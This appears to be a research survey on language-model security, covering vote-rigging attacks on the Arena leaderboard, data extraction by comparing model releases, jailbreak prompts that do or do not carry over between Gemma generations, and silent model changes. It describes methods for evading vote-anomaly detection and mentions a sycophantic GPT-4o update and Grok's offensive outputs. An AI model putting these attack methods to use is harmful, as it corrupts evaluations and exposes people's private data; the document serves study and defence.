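Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, two randomly selected models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A high rank is valuable publicity, which gives developers a reason to cheat. A cheating voter has to know which answer came from the favoured model before voting.

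Identifying a model on a voting leaderboard is easier than identifying the model behind an application, because the voter chooses the prompt and only needs to tell whether an answer came from one particular model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, first tried asking "Who are you?". For every model they report, the answers correctly gave the model's family or developer more than 90% of the time. However, Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, relied on this rule to keep their data collection from affecting the ranking. They asked models who they were and identified 64 private models from 10 providers, while 14 others remained unidentified.

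Huang and colleagues then trained classifiers that work without the name. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from each of 22 models and counted the words. A simple classifier used these counts to separate the target's answers from the rest. On ordinary English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models in their main comparison, against 50% by chance. Using only the length of the answer, accuracy was 63% to 78%. Prompts about mathematics or in languages other than English worked better, and with the best prompts accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

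Each of these classifiers works for a single prompt that the attacker has prepared in advance. Word counts are less reliable with new prompts. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on pairs of answers, exactly one of which came from the target. A detector based on word counts picked the target's answer 63% to 89% of the time, depending on the target and the source of the prompts.

Cho and Kim's own detector, InterPol, scored 89% to 100%. To train it, they fine-tuned a small model to imitate the target, then mixed its weights with those it had before fine-tuning. The mixed model's answers resemble the target's without quite matching them. The detector learns to score the target's real answers above these imitations, which become closer as training progresses. It remained accurate when they showed it only the answers, without the prompt.

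### How many votes it takes

All the attacks on Arena described here were simulations based on past votes. Huang and colleagues estimated that moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first would take 3,127 votes. Because the site has well over a hundred models, any one of them rarely appears, so the attacker would have to submit about 206,000 prompts to get enough chances to vote for Claude. Moving up one place, to fourth, would take 322 votes and 18,000 prompts.

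These vote counts may be too low. Suppose the target appears in 1.5% of battles, and the detector finds it 95% of the time but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other battles. In 100,000 battles, the attacker would cast about 1,400 correct votes and 4,900 mistaken ones. The counts that Huang and colleagues report almost exactly match the number of battles in which the target would appear, so they seem to leave out the mistaken votes. The mistaken votes would be spread over many models and might have little effect on the ranking, but they would make the attacker easier to notice.

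An attacker can also make use of battles without the target. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

It then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so a vote between two models can change the strength of a third. Suppose the target has won 60 of 100 battles against model A and has faced no other model. The best fit puts the target's strength ln(60/40) = 0.405 above A's. If false votes for A against other models raise A's strength by 0.1, the target's strength also rises by 0.1. Voting against the model ranked just above the target helps more directly.

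*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on this effect. The attacker identifies both models in every battle and casts the vote that most helps the target model. In an idealised test where the attacker always knew both models' names, 20,000 new votes raised targets by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only for the target. The attack still raised targets by 5 or 6 places when they never appeared in the new battles.

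A more realistic test used 25 models and a classifier that identified the right one about 79% of the time. Target models rose by an average of 5 places when the attacker had the full voting history, and by 3 with only the public ratings. LMArena promised in its earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but according to its April 2026 policy, Arena now releases a fraction of its data.

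Cho and Kim tried a simpler strategy that needs only four detectors, one for the target and one for each of the top three models. The attacker votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise votes against any of the top three that appear.

| Simulation | When the attacker votes | Move | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Target appears | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
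| Cho and Kim | Target appears | o3, 5th to 1st | 1,618 | 45,800 |
| Cho and Kim | Target or a leader appears | o3, 5th to 1st | 3,066 | 22,200 |
| Cho and Kim | Target appears | o3, 5th to 2nd | 564 | 16,800 |
| Cho and Kim | Target or a leader appears | o3, 5th to 2nd | 243 | 2,000 |

The two studies' totals are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues started from about 1.7 million past votes and Cho and Kim from about 140,000. New votes have more effect when there are fewer past votes.

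Better identification reduced the number of prompts an attacker needed, but by less than the choice of strategy did. Moving a Llama 4 model from 45th place to first took 64,700 prompts with InterPol and 85,200 with a detector that used word counts. Moving o3 from fifth to first took 22,200 prompts with either detector.

Changing the leader takes far fewer votes when the contest is close. Tamara Broderick's group at MIT and IBM Research found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader from one GPT-4 version to another (The Decoder, *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three votes or adding nine would also change the leader in this dataset.

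A visitor to Arena can't delete or reverse other people's votes, or choose which models to compare, so these figures don't show how much effort a real attack would take. They mainly show that the order of two nearly equal models means little. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted two models as having switched order only if their margins of error no longer overlapped, a switch took about 13 times as many changes to the votes on average.

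### Image leaderboards

On most leaderboards for image generators, the site chooses the prompts, so voters can't prepare their own. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead waited for the prompt to appear and then sent it to every model on the leaderboard. They used an existing image-recognition network to convert each picture into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for each model. They then attributed the unidentified picture to the model whose average was closest to that picture's list.

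With 30 pictures per model, this method identified the correct model out of 22 in 91% of cases. With five pictures per model, it was correct in about 85% of cases and cost about $5.40 per picture identified. Pictures from different models were easier to tell apart when the prompt was for an anime portrait or an oil painting than when it was for a logo or a city street.

A developer who only wants to recognise its own model can compare the unidentified picture with new pictures from that model alone. This takes less work but is much less accurate. At the strictest setting that Naseh and colleagues report, the method missed 35% of the target's pictures and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Since only one picture in 22 came from the target, about two thirds of the flagged pictures came from other models.

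The site could make tiny changes to each picture that move its list of numbers away from the model's average. The smallest changes tested reduced accuracy from 90% to 75%, and the largest reduced it to 46%. Larger changes are more visible, though, which is a drawback on a site where people judge how pictures look.

### Making vote-rigging expensive

Huang and colleagues don't think a leaderboard can stop a well-funded attacker completely, since the attacker could hire people to vote. They aim to raise the price. If an attack takes N actions and each account can perform m before the site blocks it, the cost is

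(N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + price of the detector.

Without any defences, the attacker's main expense is the detector, which Huang and colleagues estimate at about $440. Requiring a login raises the price of an account, limiting each account's activity reduces m, and tests that tell people from bots raise the price of an action. Arena already had bot protection, activity limits and detection of malicious users when Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024. When they published, Arena was adding logins and more bot tests, and it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

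The site could also reject prompts that someone has used before. An attacker relying on one classifier per prompt would then have to train a new one every time, at about $2.20 each, or more than $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts in the Claude example. But the classifier of Min and colleagues and InterPol both work on prompts they have not seen, so an attacker using either would avoid most of this cost.

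The site can also look for unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues calculate how likely an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user, and flag accounts whose votes are very unlikely. This catches attackers who vote at random in battles without their target model, but attackers can avoid detection by following the public ranking in those battles. To catch these attackers, the site could publish slightly altered ratings and look for accounts that follow the altered order. Larger alterations make this detection work better but make the public ranking less accurate.

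Min and colleagues found similar limits. When an attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection fell to 20%, while the target model lost less than 15% of its gain. Discarding votes that contradict the models' past results cut their strongest attacks' gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7. This filter would also remove honest votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer.

New models may be the easiest to promote. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, typically more, and may show new and leading models more often than others. An attacker would therefore see a new model more often, and each false vote would have more effect because the model has few real ones. Arena corrects for how often it shows each model, but this correction doesn't remove false votes.

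### What the difference between two releases can reveal

When a developer continues training a model on new text, phrases from that text tend to become more likely. Someone who can question both the old and the new release can look for the phrases whose probability rose most. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, proposed a measure for this called the differential score. For a phrase made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, an old model M and a new model M′, it is

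DS = sum over i of [M′(tᵢ) − M(tᵢ)],

where M(tᵢ) is the probability that M gives to token tᵢ after the tokens before it. A relative version divides each difference by M(tᵢ), the old probability.

Suppose an update to an office assistant raises the probability of "today" after "The meeting is" from 4% to 10%, and the probability of "heron" after "The password is" from 0.01% to 6%. If nothing else changes, both phrases have a differential score of about 0.06, but the relative score is 1.5 for the meeting phrase and 599 for the password phrase. The relative score therefore ranks a phrase that was almost impossible before the update above a common phrase that became slightly more common, and the former is more likely to be a secret.

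An attacker who doesn't know what to look for can't score every possible phrase, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used beam search, which builds phrases one token at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring beginnings. They trained small language models on public text, then updated them with data that included made-up secret sentences. They recovered some of those sentences by comparing the models before and after the update.

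These experiments are mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and the researchers controlled exactly what changed. A commercial release may differ from the previous one in its training data, fine-tuning and tokenizer, all of which affect the scores. The method fits best when a company makes a small update to a model with private data, such as its employees' emails.

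The attacker also needs token probabilities from both releases. If the weights are published, anyone who kept the old copy can easily compare it with the new one. With an endpoint, the old release must still be available, or the attacker must have recorded its probabilities before the update. Black-box access makes the comparison much harder. An attacker who already suspected the password prompt would need about 17 answers from the new release to see "heron" once, and about 10,000 from the old one.

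### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

People sometimes ask a company to delete their data, and the company may then have to remove the data's influence from a trained model, which is called machine unlearning. The exact method retrains the model without the data, while other methods use less compute and adjust the existing weights to get a similar result. With either method, text that the model is less likely to produce after the update may be what the company deleted.

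*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can infer whether a record was deleted from a classifier by comparing the model's outputs for that record before and after unlearning. In several cases, this worked better than attacking the original model alone, so unlearning reduced the privacy of the people who had requested deletion.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to language models in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. Their attack uses the differences between the two models' token scores to guide generation towards the deleted text. It worked even against exact unlearning, and in some cases doubled the success rate of extraction. The attacker needs the token scores of both models, which is realistic mainly when the developer has published the weights of both. Deleting data from a later release can't remove it from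 copies of the earlier one that people have already downloaded.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, whatever the attacker compares it with. In its basic form, a training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data can reach odds of at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of 73% for ε = 1. If two releases each use the record with ε = 1, the limits on the odds multiply, and an attacker who sees both can reach a probability of up to 88%. A developer who wants to protect people across many updates therefore has to split a fixed privacy budget among them.

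The usual training method limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. This makes training slower and the model less accurate. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that it reduced leakage between releases but made their models worse at predicting text. Google used the method in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, and described its performance as comparable to that of models trained without it about five years earlier.

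The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each email is a record, a password that appears in 50 emails gets much weaker protection than one that appears once. Developers can treat all of a person's data as a single record, but this requires more noise or more people's data. They can also remove duplicates and obvious secrets before training, which is easier but gives no guarantee about what remains.

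## Which weaknesses survive an update

Testers often assume that an old release's weaknesses persist in the new one. The claim can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each:

- The same input still works. A prompt that made the old release fail also makes the new one fail.
- The same kind of weakness remains, but a tester has to find a new input that triggers it.
- The old release is still in service because customers have pinned it, meaning that their software requests that exact release by name.

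### Security flaws in generated code

De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured how often AI-written programs contain security flaws and how that rate changes between releases. They tested 32 models from seven families. For each family, they chose three successive releases of the flagship (the largest model), plus smaller and cheaper versions where these existed. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800.

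The tasks come from *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether each program works and then runs it on an input designed to exploit a particular flaw. The prompts in this study didn't mention security. If 80 out of 100 programs work and 20 of those are secure, the gap between working and secure code is 60 percentage points, and 75% of the working programs are insecure.

In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure working code more often than the first one did. But the newest flagships still wrote programs that worked but were insecure, with shares ranging from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's flagship made the largest gain in secure working code, but its share of working programs rose by about as much, from 69% to 94%, so the share that worked but were insecure barely changed.

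Individual flaws changed in different ways across releases. De Moura and colleagues sorted them with a scheme from *Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study of 12 GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama models by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues. Persistent flaws stay common in every release, diverging flaws decline in some model families but not others, and regressing flaws become more common in a later release.

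| Flaw | Pattern | Share of working programs with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Log injection: an outsider can forge log entries | Persistent | Close to 100% in every family in both studies |
| HTTP response splitting: an outsider can control part of a web server's reply | Persistent, with one exception | Below half for GPT-5, then higher again for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cross-site scripting: an outsider can insert code into a web page | Diverging | Down to zero for OpenAI's flagship, still at the maximum for Qwen |
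| Out-of-bounds read: the program reads memory that it shouldn't | Regressing | 0% for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, 90% for GPT-4.1, 100% for GPT-5.2 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption: an outsider can overload the program | Regressing | Higher in the newest flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek |

The figures for out-of-bounds reads are from Cannavale and colleagues, who blame the more complicated code that newer models write. De Moura and colleagues found a similar cause for the overload flaw. Code from older releases searched a text for an exact string, while code from the newest flagships treated the string as a search pattern, which lets an outsider supply a pattern that takes a very long time to match.

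Some regressions were temporary. De Moura and colleagues also measured the share of tasks for which 50 attempts produced a working program but no secure one. This share rose by 4 to 7 percentage points in the middle releases of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, then fell in the newest. Comparing only the first and last releases would not have shown the temporary rise.

The two studies disagree about open-weight models. Cannavale and colleagues found that GPT and Claude improved while Llama, their only open family, did not, and concluded that open models were stagnating. In the later study, all five open families improved. The studies agree closely on GPT, whose gap fell from 36 to 14 points in one and from 30 to 13 in the other.

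Several flaws appear in only one or two tasks, so a jump from 0% to 90% may come from a single task. Successive releases also differ in size and in whether they reason before answering. The evidence for log injection is much stronger, because it appeared in all five programming languages and in every model family. The tasks were identical for every release, so the same inputs kept causing the same failure.

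### Harmful prompts replayed on four generations of Gemma

The programming tasks were ordinary requests, not adapted to any particular model. Prompts tuned to one release carry over much less well. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search collected up to 288 varied prompts that led a model to give harmful answers. Mitra ran the search three times on each generation, with a different random seed (starting point) each time, then sent every collection unchanged to the other three generations. A small Llama model judged the answers.

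Between 12% and 34% of the prompts in a collection produced harmful answers on the generation that the search had attacked, compared with 1.4% to 7.9% on the other generations.

| Release | Parameters | Harmful answers to prompts found on this release | Answers to the same prompts that were not refusals | Harmful answers to plain benchmark requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
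| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was worse than Gemma 2 in all three runs, and also when given plain harmful requests without any search. It was the first Gemma to accept images, and Mitra suggests the redesign may have disrupted its safety training. Other changes in training could also explain the result. Gemma 4 also accepts images, yet it was the safest of the four.

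The results also show that a type of weakness can outlast the prompts that revealed it. When the search ran on Gemma 3, 80% of its misinformation prompts succeeded. A new search on Gemma 4 still reached 53%, although the three runs varied a lot. But only 2.4% of all the prompts collected on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4. If the seven subject categories were about equally large, successful misinformation prompts made up about 11% of that collection, so roughly four fifths of them had stopped working even if every prompt that carried over was about misinformation. For cybercrime, by contrast, the success rate fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, even with a new search.

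The first version of Mitra's paper made the prompts look far more portable across generations than they were, because it counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, and many of these answers were harmless. On Gemma 4, for example, 14% to 18% of the replayed prompts avoided a refusal, but only 1.4% to 2.8% produced anything harmful. This inflated success by two to three times on the original generation and by 6 to 16 times on other generations.

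The corrected figures are also limited because each model was run only three times. A comparison of two models has six results, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of these put the three highest results in one group, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance 10% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The judge was also weak. A larger model rechecked 52 answers and agreed with 34 of the judge's 46 "harmful" verdicts. Their agreement on harmfulness had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors this large make the exact rates unreliable, but they seem unlikely to explain the large gap between original and replayed prompts.

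Other families show both progress and setbacks. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally worked less often on newer models, especially within a family. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) measured jailbreak success rates for three Claude releases: 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1, though the Fable 5.1 test used a different attacking model.

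### What a failed replay means

When an old prompt fails on a new release, the cause may be that the prompt was specific to the old model, rather than that the developer repaired the weakness. Mitra found that prompts rarely worked on earlier generations either. Only 4.7% to 7.9% of the prompts found on Gemma 2, 3 and 4 worked on Gemma 1. Google can't have repaired Gemma 1 against prompts found on later models, so most of these prompts must have failed because they were specific to another model.

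A prompt can stop working even when the model's weights stay the same. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) stored prompts that had succeeded on a model and replayed them after changing only the date in the system prompt. With the original date, all 786 successes recurred word for word. With other plausible dates, 58% to 93% of the successes survived for one type of prompt, and 81% to 93% for another.

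The likely reason is that the prompts were selected because they had worked. Such a collection includes prompts that only just worked, and a small change can make these fail. Harmless requests, which nobody had selected by outcome, were more stable. Models without a reasoning step still answered 97% to 100% of those they had answered before.

Given these figures, a single failed replay is weak evidence that a weakness has been repaired. If a repair always stops a prompt from working, and a new date alone stops 7% to 42% of prompts, then one failed replay under a new date gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 to 14 in favour of a repair (1/0.42 to 1/0.07). A real update changes much more than the date, so the true ratio is probably lower. Before calling a weakness repaired, a tester should therefore keep the system prompt, date and sampling settings fixed, and then search for new inputs of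 the same kind.

### Updates that fix some answers and break others

Some ordinary answers also get worse when an update improves a model on average. A negative flip is a question that the old release answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. "Lost" is the share of the old release's correct answers that became wrong.

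| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

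A model's average score can change only slightly in an update even when many individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 MMLU-Pro questions that the old one had answered correctly. Its total still rose by about 63, so it must have correctly answered around 428 questions that the old one had missed. Questions whose results change between versions also make good probes for telling neighbouring releases apart.

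Some of the correct answers lost in the update were probably lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions, negative flips were most common where the old model's uncertainty was high. This link was weaker for maths and weaker still for programming, so uncertainty doesn't explain all the losses.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that would predict a flip, such as a low-confidence answer from the new model or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No single sign worked best for every task and update. They then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they report in detail, this clearly raised overall accuracy in only one, by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

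Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the main approaches. One is to train the new model partly to imitate the old one, and another is to train it to keep the share of flips within a set limit. Developers can also combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers to each question. A new model that imitates the old one too closely will also copy its mistakes.

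*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips on more than 60% of examples in some updates and trained a compatibility adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to reduce them. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut negative flips by about 40% while mostly keeping the gain in accuracy. It helped most when the two releases performed about equally well. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) instead preserves how clearly the old model separated the right answer from the alternatives. This reduced flips in image classification, but the tests didn't include language models.

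Training against a specific weakness can have side effects. De Moura and colleagues recommend adding the persistent flaws to the examples used in security training, and cite the SafeCoder method as an example to follow. But in *CWEval*'s tests, a model fine-tuned with SafeCoder wrote much less code that was both working and secure than the original model did. A developer would need to measure both whether the code works and whether it is secure, before and after such training.

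### Why weaknesses persist

Reused weights and training data are the most obvious explanation for weaknesses that survive an update. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers, so shared weights can't be the whole explanation.

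The same is true of log injection, which appears in families that different companies trained separately. Cannavale and colleagues attribute it to insecure habits in the public code that all these models learn from. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the training data.

Some weaknesses have causes outside the model. In programs that check a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs had a particular flaw, compared with 4% of the Python programs. De Moura and colleagues traced the difference to the Python library, which requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it decodes a token. Updating the model doesn't change the library, so such a weakness can persist through any number of updates. Changing the library could remove it for all models.

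Two models may also share weaknesses because their internal numbers are similarly arranged, as with the image attacks that carried over between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that lay closest to it inside each model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs they share, divided by the number of pairs found in either:

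similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

where G and G′ are the two models' sets of neighbour pairs. If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Angell and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better an attack's success on one predicted its success on the other. They also trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models more alike and increased the number of failures they shared, which suggests that similarity helps cause the overlap.

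The result from Angell and colleagues is consistent with the low success rates on Gemma. They measured whether the prompts that worked best on one model were also the most likely to work on another, which can be true even when few prompts work on the second model. They also used a fixed set of known prompts in this comparison, while Mitra's search adapted its prompts to one generation.

Models that share a tokenizer can also share a narrower kind of fault, glitch tokens. These tokens make a model behave strangely, often because they were rare in its training data. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which use the same tokenizer, had 1,827 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of 65%. But Llama 2 and Vicuna models that share a tokenizer had different sets, so training also affects which tokens become glitch tokens. Sheng and Lu report that successive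 Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma releases in their study kept the same tokenizer, while Llama 3 replaced Llama 2's. A list of glitch tokens is worth retesting after an update that keeps the tokenizer, but mostly useless after one that changes it.

A developer may train a model to handle known examples without removing the underlying problem. Such narrow fixes would explain why a kind of weakness outlasts particular prompts, and Gemma 4's results on misinformation fit this explanation. However, replayed prompts also failed on generations that had received no fix, so their failure alone is weak evidence of narrow fixes.

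The evidence is stronger that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful prompts developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts developed on unrelated models did.

Training a model for a specialist field doesn't reliably remove the weaknesses it inherits from its base model. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Fourteen were medical versions of general models, and overall they were not significantly safer than the originals. Among open models, size and release date mattered most to safety. A medical model built on an old base may therefore be less safe than its own release date suggests.

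### Old releases that stay in use

A weakness can also survive because customers never switch to the updated model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) advises developers to request a fixed snapshot of a model instead of a name whose underlying version can change. This makes an application's behaviour steadier, but it also leaves the application with the snapshot's known flaws.

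In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how applications change when a provider withdraws a pinned release. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that replaced a retired model or endpoint from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. In 94% of these applications, the model's name was written directly into the code, so someone had to edit the program to switch. Applications that used only prompts typically needed about six new lines, while those with a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700.

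Many developers switched only after the shutdown. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came that late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave one year's notice for its Assistants API. Each doubling of the notice period cut the odds of a late switch by about 60%.

After a shutdown, requests to the old release normally fail, so the application no longer has that release's answers or weaknesses. This doesn't apply to published weights, which anyone can keep running. Only 8% of the switches were to another provider, so a tester who knows which release an application used before the shutdown can start with newer models from the same company.

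### What a tester can carry over

A weakness is most likely to survive an update if ordinary requests have triggered it across several releases and model families. Anyone using AI to write code for logging or web headers should expect the same flaws from the next release. De Moura and colleagues recommend manually reviewing such code, whichever model wrote it.

For flaws that vary between releases, the researchers advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever the model version changes. The checks should cover each flaw and programming language separately, because an average can improve even when one flaw returns. Results for a flagship model also don't automatically apply to a smaller model from the same release. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on more than half of the 16 most common flaws, while the flagship's security stayed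 about the same.

Prompts tuned to an old release are worth keeping because they are easy to rerun on the new one. A prompt that still works proves that the weakness remains, but if it fails, the tester has to search again before concluding that the weakness is gone. It is sensible to begin with the subjects in which the old release failed. The tester should also include some in which it did well, since an update can make a model worse, as when Gemma 3 did much worse than Gemma 2 on misinformation. For a fine-tuned model, the best starting point is the known failures of its base model, if the tester can establish which model that is.

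Old test results remain useful for an application that still calls a pinned release, as long as the system prompt and the other software around the model haven't changed.

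## Detecting an unannounced change to a model

Even an exact release name specifies at most the model's weights. The provider can still change the serving software, the chips or a hidden system prompt, often without notice.

### Documented silent changes

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first fault to August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type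 of server.

The other two faults affected how the software picked tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other appeared after Anthropic removed an old workaround for a rounding problem. The removal exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

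Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, and the company started investigating late that month. Complaints about Claude Code rose again in 2026, and Anthropic published another postmortem in April. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions.

xAI's chatbot Grok changed for a different reason. The version on the social network X has a system prompt, and anyone who can edit it can change Grok's behaviour without touching the weights. In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. On May 14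 another unauthorised edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, as xAI explained in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions, as reported in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

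A provider can also change a model's weights without changing its name. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied, and an auditor who has certified a model has the same problem.

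The system behind a model name keeps changing even when the name refers to a dated snapshot. OpenAI used to recommend that developers watch system_fingerprint, a label that some of its endpoints return with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. (OpenAI assigns this label, so it isn't a fingerprint in the sense of a pattern in the answers.) Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names for two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 labels. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and the most common one never accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different labels. These results show that configurations vary constantly, but they don't show whether the answers changed. OpenAI has since marked the label as deprecated.

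*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator. The researchers ran it eight times in May 2026 and found a strong effect in every run. When they repeated it in June with the same snapshot, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. They concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. However, a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce an identical zero in every run, and OpenAI has not confirmed a change. Regular monitoring of the endpoint would have provided independent evidence of whether the model had changed.

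### Model Equality Testing

An endpoint's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so a tester has to show that the old and new answers differ by more than this ordinary variation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If a and a′ are two old answers to a prompt, b and b′ are two new ones, and E means the average over all such pairs, then

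MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)].

If the endpoint hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, so the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Suppose the endpoint used to answer a question "yes" 90% of the time and now does 60% of the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Then k averages 0.82 for two old answers, 0.52 for two new ones, and 0.58 for an old and a new one, so the MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

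Exact matching is little use for longer answers, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the endpoint returns only text. This measure can in principle miss some differences, but it needed fewer answers than the alternatives they tried.

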